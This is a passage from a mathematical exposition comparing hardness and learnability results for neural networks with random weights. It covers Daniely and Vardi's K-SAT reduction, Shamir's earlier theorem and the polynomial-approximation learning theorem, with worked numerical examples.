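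The reduction may work only for very large formulas. A sample of v³ examples requires about v⁴ clauses, and the known algorithms can refute such formulas unless K, the number of literals per clause, is at least 9. A random clause with nine literals is false with probability 1/512. With (log₂ v)² terms per example, the expected number of wrong labels drops below one only when v is greater than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For a million variables, the reduction would need about 21,000 terms per example, giving a network with 21,000 hidden units and 21 billion inputs. The theorem is therefore about growth rates and doesn't show that a network of any particular size is hard to learn.

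### One hidden unit per term

The next task is to build a network that evaluates these DNF formulas under ψ. We write ψ as a list of v numbers, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Daniely and Vardi encode each term as a list of v + 1 numbers. Each variable gets 1 if it appears unnegated in the term, −1 if negated, and 0 if it does not appear. The last number is always −(K − 1).

Take K = 3 and four variables, and consider the term "x₁ and not x₃ and x₄". It is the negation of the clause "not x₁ or x₃ or not x₄". Its code is

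(1, 0, −1, 1, −2).

The hidden unit's weights are w = (ψ, 1), the assignment followed by a 1. The weighted sum is ψ₁ − ψ₃ + ψ₄ − 2, so each true literal adds 1 and each false literal subtracts 1.

| True literals | Weighted sum | Output of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 | 0 |

The sum is 1 if all three literals are true and at most −1 otherwise, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when the term is true. For general K, a term with f false literals gives the sum 1 − 2f.

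The reduction encodes a whole DNF by concatenating the codes of its m terms into one input vector of n = (v + 1)m numbers. The network has m hidden units. Unit i applies the weights w to the i-th block of the input and has weight zero on every other block. All the units use the same w, so this is a simple convolutional network with filter w.

The network needs its clipping step because the hidden units together output the number of true terms. A fresh group of 100 clauses with K = 3 produces 12.5 true terms on average, so without clipping the network would typically output about 12 where the label is 1. The reduction cannot use the number of true terms as the label instead, because counting them requires knowing ψ.

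An efficient learner for these networks would already contradict the K-SAT assumption. But their weights are contrived in a way that a sceptic would object to, because nearly all of them are zero and the rest encode the solution to a puzzle.

### Making the weights Gaussian

Let W be the n × m matrix of these contrived weights, and let M be an invertible n × n matrix. Replace each input x by x′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹x, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Then

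(MW)ᵀx′ = WᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹x = Wᵀx.

The weighted sums stay the same, so the network with weights MW gives x′ the same label that the old network gave x. This step doesn't require knowing W, because it only transforms the inputs.

The new weights MW must also follow the Gaussian distribution exactly, whatever W is. The distribution of MW generally depends on W, which would be a problem if W were completely unknown. But the positions of W's nonzero entries are already known, and each of these entries is 1 or −1, so only their signs are unknown.

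Daniely and Vardi choose M to fit this pattern. They divide it into an m × m grid of square blocks, each with v + 1 rows. Every block is a diagonal matrix, and its diagonal entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. (In an ordinary block-diagonal matrix, by contrast, the blocks away from the main diagonal are zero.)

With two hidden units and blocks of size two, the filter is w = (w₁, w₂), and the matrices are:

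```
     w₁  0           a  0  b  0            a·w₁  b·w₁
W =  w₂  0      M =  0  c  0  d      MW =  c·w₂  d·w₂
     0   w₁          e  0  f  0            e·w₁  f·w₁
     0   w₂          0  g  0  h            g·w₂  h·w₂
```

Each entry of MW is one of eight Gaussian numbers multiplied by 1 or −1, and no number appears twice. A centred Gaussian is symmetric, so changing the sign of a draw does not change its distribution. The entries of MW are therefore independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ for every choice of signs in w, so someone who saw only MW would learn nothing about ψ.

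A numerical example shows that the labels survive. Suppose there is one variable, ψ makes it false, and each term has one literal, so that w = (−1, 1). The DNF "x₁ or not x₁" then has the code x = (1, 0, −1, 0). The old weighted sums are −1 and 1, and the label is 1. Let a = 2 and b = e = f = 1, which are round numbers standing in for Gaussian draws. Solving Mᵀx′ = x gives x′ = (2, 0, −3, 0), provided that M is invertible. The columns of MW are (−2, c, −1, g) and (−1, d, −1, h), so the new weighted sums are

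(−2)·2 + (−1)·(−3) = −1 and (−1)·2 + (−1)·(−3) = 1.

Together, the reductions turn a satisfiable formula into a D_mat-realizable sample with probability approaching 1, because a network with Gaussian weights produces every label. A random formula still yields a scattered sample, since the reduction draws M independently of the labels. As the previous section showed, an efficient learner could distinguish the two kinds of sample, so it would refute random K-SAT formulas.

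The new inputs x′ and the new weights MW both depend on M, so the inputs depend on the weights, as the definition of a D_mat-realizable sample allows.

### How long the inputs become

The original codes are short. For K = 3, each term's code has length √7, so an input made of 100 terms has length √700, or about 26. In general the length is at most (log v)² once v is large enough. Multiplying by the inverse of Mᵀ can make the inputs much longer.

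The smallest singular value of M, written s_min(M), is the smallest factor by which M stretches any vector. M⁻¹ and its transpose can therefore lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/s_min(M). If s_min(M) is close to zero, M shrinks vectors in some direction to almost nothing, and inverting M can produce very large inputs.

In the small example, the first and third coordinates mix only with each other, and so do the second and fourth. M therefore splits into two 2 × 2 matrices, one containing a, b, e and f and the other c, d, g and h. With the numbers above, the smallest singular value of the first matrix is about 0.38, so its inverse can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 2.62. In the example, the inverse turned (1, −1), of length 1.41, into (2, −3), of length 3.61.

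In the same way, the full matrix M splits into v + 1 separate m × m matrices with independent Gaussian entries, and s_min(M) is at least the smallest singular value found among them. A theorem by Rudelson and Vershynin from 2008 bounds each one. If A is such a matrix with σ = 1, then for every t ≥ 0

Pr[ s_min(A) ≤ t/√m ] ≤ Ct + cᵐ,

where C > 0 and c < 1 are constants. A singular value far below 1/√m is thus unlikely in any one matrix, but among v + 1 matrices the worst may be roughly v times smaller. Daniely and Vardi set m = (log v)² and t = 1/(v log v). Adding up the failure probabilities of all v + 1 matrices gives about C/log v plus a negligible term, which tends to zero. With high probability, therefore,

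s_min(M) > σ / (v (log v)²).

Dividing the original length bound of (log v)² by this quantity gives new inputs of length at most v(log v)⁴/σ, which is less than n(log n)²/σ.

This bound is still much larger than the n^ε/σ in the theorem. To close the gap, Daniely and Vardi add zeros to the end of every input until it has N = n^(2/ε) entries (n⁴ when ε = 1/2). They also extend the weight matrix with fresh Gaussian rows for the new positions. These weights multiply only zeros, so the labels do not change, and the larger matrix is still exactly Gaussian. The padding also leaves each input's Euclidean norm unchanged. Since n = N^(ε/2), the old bound n(log n)²/σ is at most N^ε/σ for large n.

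Padding makes the inputs shorter only relative to their dimension. All the difficulty remains in the first N^(ε/2) coordinates, and a learner could notice that the rest are always zero and ignore them. For small ε, the theorem also uses the K-SAT assumption for many more clauses. For example, ε = 1/10 gives N = n²⁰, so a sample of N² examples contains n⁴⁰ examples, and the proof then starts from formulas with v⁴² clauses. The algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite can refute these formulas unless K is at least 85. The required K increases as ε shrinks or the sample grows, so the assumption has to allow K to depend on the number of clauses.

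Even the padded inputs are related to the weights in a very unusual way. Every weighted sum on a hard input is an odd whole number between −(2K − 1) and 1, as it was before the change of coordinates. For an input of length N^ε/σ chosen independently of W, each weighted sum would be Gaussian with standard deviation N^ε, and would usually be far larger in magnitude. Daniely and Vardi leave open whether the theorem holds for shorter inputs.

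## Which features of the Gaussian distribution the proof uses

Daniely and Vardi's proof uses only two features of the Gaussian distribution. First, the distribution must stay the same when signs change, because the reduction multiplies random numbers by unknown signs. Second, the reduction inverts a random matrix M, so M must be invertible, and its smallest singular value must be large enough to keep the new inputs from becoming extremely long. The proof doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bell curve, which matters because no real network has exactly Gaussian weights.

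### Weight distributions that the theorem covers

The general theorem applies when the weights are independent draws of a symmetric random variable z with standard deviation σ, provided that z has thin tails. Thin tails here means that, for some fixed b and every t > 0,

Pr[ |z|/σ > t ] ≤ 2 exp(−t²/b²).

Such variables are called subgaussian. Examples include a weight drawn uniformly from the interval from −r to r, and a weight that equals r or −r with equal probability.

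With weights of ±r, invertibility needs some care. In the earlier example with two hidden units, M splits into 2 × 2 matrices, one of which has determinant af − be. If all four entries are ±1, then af and be are independent random signs, and the determinant is zero half the time. With v + 1 such matrices, M would almost never have an inverse. Larger matrices of random signs are much safer. Tikhomirov (2022), in *Quantitative invertibility of non-Hermitian random matrices*, reports that for every ε > 0 an m × m matrix A of random signs satisfies

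Pr[ s_min(A) ≤ t/√m ] ≤ Ct + C(1/2 + ε)ᵐ,

where C depends only on ε. When m = (log v)², the last term shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in v, so with high probability all v + 1 matrices are invertible.

Sign changes can alter a Gaussian distribution whose entries are correlated. Suppose that two weights of the same hidden unit have variance 1 and covariance 0.9. Flipping the sign of one changes the covariance to −0.9. Daniely and Vardi therefore start from the result for independent weights and apply a fixed linear map. If Σ is the desired covariance matrix, some matrix A turns a vector of independent standard Gaussians into one with covariance Σ. Replacing W by AW and each input x by (Aᵀ)⁻¹x leaves the labels unchanged. The inputs grow by a factor of at most 1/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the factor is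 about 3.2.

The theorem also covers weight vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius r. The entries of such a vector depend on each other, because their squares add up to r², but flipping any of their signs leaves the distribution unchanged. For this case, the proof needs a different invertibility theorem, by Adamczak and colleagues, that allows this dependence.

| Weight distribution | Hard inputs have length at most |
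|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, standard deviation σ | n^ε/σ |
| Independent uniform on [−r, r] | n^ε/r |
| Independent ±r | n^ε/r |
| Gaussian columns with covariance Σ | n^ε/√λ_min |
| Columns uniform on a sphere of radius r | a constant times n^1.5 (log n)⁴/r |

The bound for the sphere looks much worse, mainly because the proof omits the padding step. Padding lengthens the inputs with zeros and adds fresh rows to W, which is possible when the weights are independent. On a sphere, adding nonzero entries to a column that already has length r would make it too long. A typical weight on the sphere has size σ = r/√n, and in terms of σ the bound is n(log n)⁴/σ. This is close to the n(log n)²/σ that the Gaussian proof gives before padding.

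### Weight distributions outside the theorem

**Non-zero mean.** If the weights are Gaussian with mean μ > 0, the proof fails at the change of signs. An entry of MW would have mean μ where the hidden filter contains a 1 and mean −μ where it contains a −1. The new weights would then depend on the secret assignment ψ and no longer follow the intended distribution, so the learner's guarantee would not apply to them. The invertibility step would still work, since Tikhomirov cites a bound by Sankar, Spielman and Teng for a Gaussian matrix plus any fixed matrix.

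A small change to the reduction repairs this. Replace each input x by the doubled input (x, −x). A hidden unit with weight vector (u, u′) then computes

⟨u, x⟩ − ⟨u′, x⟩ = ⟨u − u′, x⟩.

The means cancel, and the entries of u − u′ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation √2·σ. Inputs that are hard for centred weights with this standard deviation therefore become hard inputs for the shifted weights. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric about zero, so the same argument works for independent weights from any subgaussian distribution with non-zero variance, even one that produces only positive weights.

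Some symmetric distributions have heavy tails, meaning they produce very large weights much more often than a Gaussian does. Sign changes still cause no problem, but the invertibility theorem that Daniely and Vardi cite requires subgaussian entries. In *Coverings of random ellipsoids*, Rebrova and Tikhomirov (2015) proved a bound of the same form for independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and finite variance. Using their theorem instead extends the hardness proof to symmetric distributions with finite variance.

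The case of infinite variance is less settled. *The smallest singular value of heavy-tailed not necessarily i.i.d. random matrices* (2018) says it is unclear whether to expect such a bound in general, but also mentions a theorem for entries with bounded probability density, a condition that the Cauchy distribution satisfies despite its infinite variance.

**Very sparse weights.** Suppose each weight is zero with probability 1 − p and Gaussian otherwise. For a fixed p, such as 1/10, this distribution is symmetric and subgaussian, so the theorem applies. If p shrinks quickly as n grows, M is likely to contain a row of zeros and so cannot be inverted. In an m × m matrix, each row is zero with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. For m = 100 and p = 0.02 this is about 0.13, so the matrix has about 13 zero rows on average. For sparse matrices of zeros and ones, Tikhomirov reports that a zero row or column is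 essentially the main cause of singularity.

Since M has n rows, the proof needs pm to be larger than about ln n. If n is a million and m = (ln n)², or about 191, p must be at least about 7%. Each hidden unit must then use at least about 70,000 of the inputs, although a wider network could use sparser weights.

None of this implies that sparse networks are easy to learn. Vardi's hardness result covers halfspaces that each depend on fewer than log n inputs. Those weights are far sparser, but an adversary chooses them. If p is so small that nearly every draw of W is entirely zero, the network always outputs 0 and learning is trivial. Hardness therefore requires some limit on sparsity, but the proof does not show what that limit is.

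### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, to many parts of its input. Daniely and Vardi consider a simple version in which these parts, called patches, do not overlap. Each hidden unit applies the same filter w to its own patch of t numbers. The network sums and clips the results as before, but only the t filter weights are random.

The reduction from K-SAT produces a network of this form, with filter entries of ±1. To randomise the filter, one multiplies its j-th entry by a random number z_j and divides the j-th entry of every patch by z_j. This leaves the weighted sums unchanged. If the z_j are symmetrically distributed about zero, the new filter's entries have the same distribution as the z_j.

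Invertibility only requires every z_j to be non-zero, and the inputs stay reasonably short if no z_j is tiny, so the proof needs no theorem about random matrices. The formal condition is that Pr[ |z| < f(t) ] shrinks faster than 1/t for some positive function f, which gives inputs of length at most about (log t)²/f(t). Weights of ±r satisfy this with f(t) = r. The smallest of t Gaussian draws in absolute value is typically around σ/t, which leads to a bound of n log n/σ. The condition doesn't restrict large values, so even a Cauchy filter satisfies it. But the expected number of zeros in the whole filter must tend to zero, which rules out ordinary sparse filters.

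The result also holds for max-pooling, where the network outputs its largest hidden value instead of a clipped sum. On the hard inputs every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1, so the two rules give the same output.

One case comes close to common practice. Xavier weights, a standard choice of starting values for training, are independent centred Gaussians with variance one over the number of inputs to a unit. That number is t here, so σ = 1/√t. To make the inputs short relative to their dimension, Daniely and Vardi add patches of zeros until n = tᶜ for some whole number c. Their bound for Gaussian filters is then n^(3/c)/σ, which for Xavier weights equals

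n^(3/c) · √t = n^(3.5/c).

With c = 7 this is √n, so the hard inputs have norms no larger than those of ordinary normalised data. But they look very different, because only about (log t)² of the t⁶ patches contain any nonzero entries. Each added patch also adds a hidden unit, so this network has n^(6/7) hidden units instead of about (log n)².

### Properties that most random networks share

A theorist might hope to avoid the hardness result by assuming some helpful property of the weights instead of a particular distribution. Daniely and Vardi call a property natural if it holds with high probability when the weights are random. They show that no natural property can be enough for efficient learning on every input distribution:

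1. Let P be a property that a matrix W drawn from one of the distributions in the table has with probability at least 9/10.
2. Suppose that an efficient algorithm learns every network whose weights have P. For each such network and every input distribution, it succeeds with probability at least 9/10.
3. If W is random, the probability that W has P and the algorithm succeeds is at least 9/10 × 9/10 = 0.81.
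4. This is more than 3/4, so the algorithm learns random-weight networks, which contradicts the hardness theorem.

The algorithm may fail completely on weights without P, because these are too rare to matter.

This means that assuming nearly orthogonal weight vectors and a well-conditioned weight matrix does not make learning efficient, even though together they would seem to make a network well behaved. Both are natural properties. For example, with Gaussian weights, 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is typically about 0.01 in size, and the probability that it exceeds 0.05 for any of the 4,950 pairs is below 0.3%. The largest singular value of W is also almost certainly less than 1.4 times the smallest.

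The threshold of 9/10 isn't essential. As explained earlier, one can rerun the reduction with fresh weights, so a learner that succeeds with any fixed positive probability would still break the K-SAT assumption. The argument therefore applies to a property that holds for 1% of random matrices at every size, just as it does to one that holds for 90%. To avoid it, a property must become ever rarer as the network grows.

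Some rare properties of the weights make learning easy. Suppose all m hidden units have the same weight vector u, an event with probability zero under Gaussian weights. The network then computes clip(m · relu(⟨u, x⟩)). A label of 0 means that ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ 0, a label of 1 means that m⟨u, x⟩ ≥ 1, and a label y in between means that m⟨u, x⟩ = y. Linear programming finds a vector that satisfies all these conditions in polynomial time, and with enough examples this vector predicts new labels well.

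This example is artificial, but training might produce more interesting rare properties because it fits the weights to data instead of drawing them at random. Daniely and Vardi suggest looking for useful "unnatural" properties to get positive results. Their corollary also does not rule out assumptions that connect the weights to the inputs, because P concerns only the weights.

### An earlier theorem for a restricted class of algorithms

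Shamir (2018), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, had already used a linear change of coordinates to study networks with well-behaved weights. His theorem concerns one fixed target network at a time, so it has to restrict the learner somehow. Otherwise, an algorithm could have the target built in and return it without looking at the data.

Shamir considers only linearly invariant algorithms. If every input x in the sample is replaced by Mx, where M is any invertible matrix, such an algorithm must return a predictor that gives each Mx the same output that the original predictor gave x. In particular, changing the units of measurement cannot affect the algorithm's predictions on the sample.

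Let W★ be any weight matrix whose columns are linearly independent and have length at most proportional to the input dimension, and let the number of hidden units grow faster than the logarithm of that dimension. Shamir proves, under the K-SAT assumption, that no efficient linearly invariant algorithm can learn the network with weights W★ on every distribution over inputs of bounded length. The bound on input length grows as the smallest singular value of W★ approaches zero.

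The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a linearly invariant algorithm learns W★ on every input distribution, and let W be another matrix of the same size with linearly independent columns. Then W = MᵀW★ for some invertible matrix M, so the W network gives x the same label that the W★ network gives Mx. The algorithm can learn from the pairs (Mx, y), because the W★ network produces those labels. By invariance, it must do just as well on the original pairs (x, y), up to a small error on new inputs. It would therefore learn every such network W, which is known to be hard.

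Columns of Gaussian weights are linearly independent with probability 1, so the theorem applies to almost every random draw. In this respect it is stronger than Daniely and Vardi's theorem, which concerns typical draws. However, it covers far fewer algorithms and excludes ordinary gradient descent.

Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weight vector by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, the unit's weighted sum on a new input depends on the data only through the labels and the inner products between inputs. Rotating all the inputs preserves these inner products, but linear maps in general do not. For example, if a single linear unit starts with zero weights and trains on one example, x = (1, 1) with label 1, using half the squared error as the loss and step size η, one gradient step gives the weights ηx and the prediction 2η on x. If we measure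 the first coordinate in units ten times smaller, x becomes (10, 1) and the same step gives the prediction 101η.

Some methods do belong to Shamir's class. *Generalized Optimization* (2021) shows that Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, is unaffected by any invertible linear change. Shamir proves that gradient descent joins the class if it first whitens the data, transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) introduces K-FAC, a practical training method that is approximately invariant to such changes of the input. But plain gradient descent could still have avoided the difficulty by using the original coordinates.

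Daniely and Vardi closed this gap by making the change of coordinates random. Shamir's proof requires an algorithm that behaves the same way before and after the change. In Daniely and Vardi's proof, the transformed weights follow exactly the distribution for which the learner is guaranteed to succeed, so the guarantee applies however the learner treats coordinates.

A more recent theorem concerns gradient descent directly and needs no assumption about K-SAT. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) suppose that gradient descent with small batches and gradients of limited precision can learn every function in some class on every input distribution. They prove that if a target is drawn from the class according to any probability distribution, then with probability at least 99/100 a weighted sum of randomly drawn functions,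 called random features, can approximate it. The number of features is at most polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of parameters and the inverse of the gradient precision.

The theorem allows any distribution over targets, so it also applies to weight distributions that are neither symmetric nor safely invertible. But the theorem by itself does not show that random-weight networks are hard to learn. That would require a proof that most of them have no such approximation by random features.

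## What changes when the inputs are fixed before the weights are drawn

In Daniely and Vardi's hardness theorem, the adversary sees the weights before choosing the inputs. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely and colleagues instead fix the input distribution before drawing the weights, and they prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can then learn random networks of constant depth to any constant accuracy.

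### What the algorithm guarantees

The target is a fully connected network with n inputs. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function σ to every result, while the output layer only multiplies. All the weights, including the output layer's, are Xavier weights. The activation must be L-Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds L in magnitude. Daniely and colleagues also scale it so that σ(z)² averages 1 when z is a standard Gaussian. The ReLU then becomes √2 · relu(z), with L = √2. The absolute value |z| needs no scaling and has L = 1.

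An adversary first picks any distribution D over inputs of length exactly √n, and then the weights are drawn at random. As before, the learner receives labelled examples with inputs from D and returns a predictor h.

For a network with one output, the error is |h(x) − f(x)| averaged over the weights, the examples and a new input x from D, where f is the target. Always predicting 0 gives an error of about 0.8, because the output of a wide network on a fixed input is roughly a standard Gaussian. For every constant ε > 0, there is a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of at most ε. Such a family of algorithms is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

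The number of layers must stay constant as n grows. This restriction matters because learnability drops exponentially with depth, as *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows for units that output only a sign. Each hidden layer must also have at least a constant number of units, which depends on the accuracy, the depth and the activation.

### Replacing the activation with a polynomial

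Take an input x of length √n and a hidden unit in the first layer whose n weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. If x does not depend on the weights, the unit's weighted sum is a standard Gaussian, whatever direction x points in. A polynomial that approximates the activation σ well on typical Gaussian values can therefore replace σ, even if the polynomial is badly wrong far from zero.

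Hermite polynomials are the natural tool for this. The first three are

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2.

If z is a standard Gaussian, the product of two different normalized Hermite polynomials h_i(z) and h_j(z) averages 0, and the square of each one averages 1. Any activation σ considered here is a sum a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where a_j is the average of σ(z)h_j(z). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that cutting this sum off at degree k gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. This error, written e_k, is the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients.

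For the unscaled ReLU, the best polynomial of degree 2 is approximately

q(z) = 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z².

| z | relu(z) | q(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 15.1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.1 |

The large errors at −10 and 10 hardly matter, since a standard Gaussian reaches such values with probability about 10⁻²³. The root-mean-square error of q is 0.11, which is 15% of the ReLU's root-mean-square value.

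Daniely and colleagues replace every activation in the target with such a polynomial, keep the weights, and call the result a shadow network. With one hidden layer, it computes a polynomial of degree k in the inputs. The random output weights do not change the size of the approximation error on average, so the shadow network's error is at most √(2e_k).

The learner cannot build the shadow network because it has no access to the weights, but it only needs a good polynomial to exist. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) describes the standard way to find one, which is to compute every product of at most k input coordinates and fit a linear predictor to these products. With n input coordinates, there are about nᵏ products, which is polynomial in n when k is constant. For n = 1,000 and k = 2, the learner fits 501,501 coefficients.

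The approximation scheme can be ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. An earlier theorem by Daniely shows that SGD on a ReLU network with Xavier initialization learns polynomials of constant degree if their coefficients are at most polynomially large. Daniely and colleagues check that the shadow network meets this condition. The network that SGD trains need not resemble the target.

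### Deeper networks and the degree they need

In a deeper network, the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first. The shadow network's first-layer outputs differ somewhat from the real network's, and the vector of outputs no longer has exactly the right length. The length error is small in a wide layer, where the squared length is a sum over many independent units, so it is close to its expected value. The weighted sums in the next layer are then nearly standard Gaussians, and the same polynomial works.

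The proof requires a width that is constant but enormous. With two or more hidden layers and k = 12, for example, the length must be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, which takes more than 10³⁰ units. Daniely and colleagues conjecture that this requirement can be relaxed.

To handle the first problem, they bound how much each layer can amplify a difference between the real and shadow values. In their bound, a difference of r going into a layer becomes at most a constant times √r coming out, plus the error from replacing that layer's activation. Applying this to one layer after another gives the main theorem. For a network of depth i, which has i − 1 hidden layers, some polynomial of degree k^(i−1) has average error at most

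14(L + 1)³ / k^(1/2^(i−1)).

The degree is k^(i−1) because each hidden layer applies a polynomial of degree k to the previous layer's polynomials.

For depth 2, L = 1 and a target error of 0.1, the bound of 112/√k requires √k = 1,120, or k = 1,254,400. The running time is then n to a power of more than a million, which is polynomial but useless in practice.

This degree is huge mostly because the general formula is loose. For depth 2, the bound √(2e_k) applies directly, and Daniely and colleagues prove that e_k ≤ L²/(k + 1). A degree of about 200 is then enough for an error of 0.1. For the absolute value, calculating the Hermite coefficients exactly shows that degree 8 is enough. But 1,000 inputs still have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ products of degree at most 8, far too many to compute one by one.

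At depth 3, the general formula requires k of about 1.6 × 10¹² and a degree of about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Much of this increase seems avoidable. The bound contains a square root because the proof uses 1 − r as a lower bound on the correlation between two points on the sphere, where r is their distance divided by the sphere's radius. The exact correlation is 1 − r²/2. With this value, the same argument shows that the error grows by at most a constant factor per layer, and the degree for depth 3 falls to about 20 million.

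### Smooth activations

The bound e_k ≤ L²/(k + 1) uses only the first derivative of the activation. If the activation has more derivatives of moderate size, each one improves the bound by another factor of roughly 1/k. This does not apply to the ReLU, because it has a kink at zero.

One smooth example is the S-shaped function

σ(z) = ∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²/2) dt.

Daniely and colleagues prove that e_k ≤ 2⁻ᵏ for this function. Once the function is scaled as the theorem requires, a depth-2 network needs degree 9 for an error of 0.1 and degree 22 for an error of 0.001. With only the Lipschitz bound, the same network would need degrees of about 380 and 3.8 million.

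For such activations, the running time at constant depth i is N raised to a power proportional to

(log(14(L + 1)³/ε))^(i−1),

where N is the total number of inputs and units. If ε shrinks like 1/n, the exponent is a power of log n. A running time of this kind is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. The result also covers a smoothed version of the ReLU, though not the ReLU itself.

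### Comparing the two theorems

The 2020 and 2023 theorems both concern networks with Gaussian weights, and both let an adversary choose the input distribution. They differ in several other ways:

| | Hardness theorem (2020) | Learning theorem (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of choices | Weights, then input distribution | Input distribution, then weights |
| Input length under Xavier weights | At most n^(1/2+c), for any small c > 0 | Exactly √n |
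| Hidden layers | One | Any constant number |
| Units per hidden layer | About (log n)² | At least a constant |
| Output | Plain sum, clipped to the range 0 to 1 | Sum with random weights, unclipped |
| Accuracy | Average squared error of 1/10 | Any constant average error |

Width and accuracy cannot explain the opposite conclusions. For large n, (log n)² exceeds the constant width that the learning theorem requires, and that theorem achieves errors well below 1/10. But the input lengths and outputs do differ, so we still have to check whether the order of choices matters by itself.

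A direct test is to keep Daniely and Vardi's network, with its clipped sum and m hidden units, and change only the order. Fix an input x of any length, and then draw independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ. (Here σ is a number again, not an activation.) The sum of the m ReLU outputs has mean

μ = m · σ‖x‖ / √(2π)

and variance μ²(π − 1)/m. Since the m units are independent, their total is usually close to μ. Now predict μ if it is below 1, and predict 1 otherwise. If μ ≤ 1, the expected squared error is at most (π − 1)/m, because clipping never moves two numbers further apart. If μ is larger, a total below 1 is even less likely, and the same bound holds.

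For m = 100, the expected squared error is at most 0.022. By Markov's inequality, the rule's average squared error exceeds 1/10 with probability at most 0.22 over the draw of the weights. The rule therefore meets Daniely and Vardi's definition of successful learning, which allows a failure probability of 1/4. It uses only the length of x and needs no labelled examples. Fixing the inputs before drawing the weights thus makes their problem trivial, even with clipping, a narrow hidden layer and very long inputs.

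This rule is wrong on about half of the hard inputs from the K-SAT reduction. Those inputs are long enough that μ is far above 1, so the rule always predicts 1. But the inputs depend on the weights so that every weighted sum is at most 1, and about half of the labels are 0.

The learning theorem is harder to prove than this test might suggest, because it covers networks whose output weights have random signs. The length of x therefore doesn't predict whether the output is positive or negative, and the learner has to use the labels.

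It is less clear whether the networks in the learning theorem become hard to learn on the sphere of radius √n if the weights are drawn first and the inputs may depend on them. No result cited here shows this. Daniely and Vardi's hardness proof for fully connected networks needs clipping and allows inputs slightly longer than √n. Their theorem for convolutional networks with Xavier weights covers inputs of length at most √n, but Daniely and colleagues leave the analysis of random convolutional networks to future work.

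### How inputs chosen later defeat the polynomial

An adversary who knows the weights can choose inputs whose weighted sums are very unlike Gaussian draws. Suppose the network has 10,000 input coordinates and Xavier weights, so the allowed input length is 100. The adversary can point x along one hidden unit's weight vector. That vector has length close to 1, so the unit's weighted sum is about 100 instead of the usual size of about 1. The ReLU then outputs about 100, but the polynomial q gives about 2,045.

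The adversary can also cause a large error without any large values. If a network adds up the outputs of 100 hidden units and has many more inputs than units, some x of length 100 makes all 100 weighted sums exactly 0. Every ReLU then outputs 0, whereas q gives 0.2 for each unit, a total of 20. The errors of q add up because they all have the same sign, whereas on an input chosen in advance they average to zero and largely cancel between units.

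A polynomial of higher degree would reduce these errors. But under the K-SAT assumption, no constant degree is enough for all inputs chosen after the weights. If some polynomial of constant degree usually fitted the labels on Daniely and Vardi's hard samples with a squared error below 1/10, least squares would find a fit at least as good in polynomial time. One could then use least squares, like any efficient learner, to refute random K-SAT formulas.

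The theorems differ in whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the weights. The learning theorem states that for every input distribution, the polynomial works for most weights. The hardness theorem rules out the stronger claim that for most weights, an efficient learner works for every input distribution. To see how the first claim can hold without the second, suppose that each input gives a large error for 1% of weight matrices. Each matrix may then have its own 1% of bad inputs. A distribution chosen before the weights puts, on average over the weights, only 1% of its probability on bad inputs, while one chosen afterwards can put all of its probability on them.

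Karchmer and Malach use the stronger order in their theorem on gradient descent and random features. They draw the target first and then require the features to work for every input distribution. The products of input coordinates are also a fixed set of features, but the 2023 theorem's guarantee for them holds only in the weaker order.

### Why constant accuracy is a real limitation

For the ReLU and other Lipschitz activations, the learning algorithm's running time is N raised to a power proportional to

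(14(L + 1)³/ε)^((i−1)·2^(i−1)).

This running time is polynomial in N for any fixed ε, but exponential in a power of 1/ε. At depth 2 the exponent of N grows like 1/ε², so halving the error quadruples the exponent, for example from N¹⁰ to N⁴⁰.

Efficient learning would require a running time polynomial in 1/ε as well. This requirement matters when the error must shrink as the network grows. If ε = 1/√n, the bound for depth 2 and L = 1 requires a degree of about 2n, and the number of products to compute is exponential in n. For n = 1,000, that number is more than 10⁸⁰⁰. Even if the error shrinks as slowly as 1/log n, the exponent is proportional to (log n)² and the running time is no longer polynomial.

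In standard PAC learning with yes-or-no labels, boosting is the usual way to improve on constant accuracy. It runs the learner repeatedly, each time putting more probability on the inputs that earlier predictors got wrong. Boosting does not work here because these new distributions depend on the target's weights, and the learning guarantee of Daniely and colleagues covers only input distributions fixed before those weights are drawn.

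Daniely and colleagues say the central open question is whether an algorithm can learn random networks in time polynomial in both the network size and 1/ε. They note that this is open even for depth-2 networks with two hidden ReLUs. Such an algorithm could not rely on polynomial approximation or other kernel methods, since earlier work by Yehudai and Shamir implies that these cannot achieve that running time even for a single unit.

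### Later work

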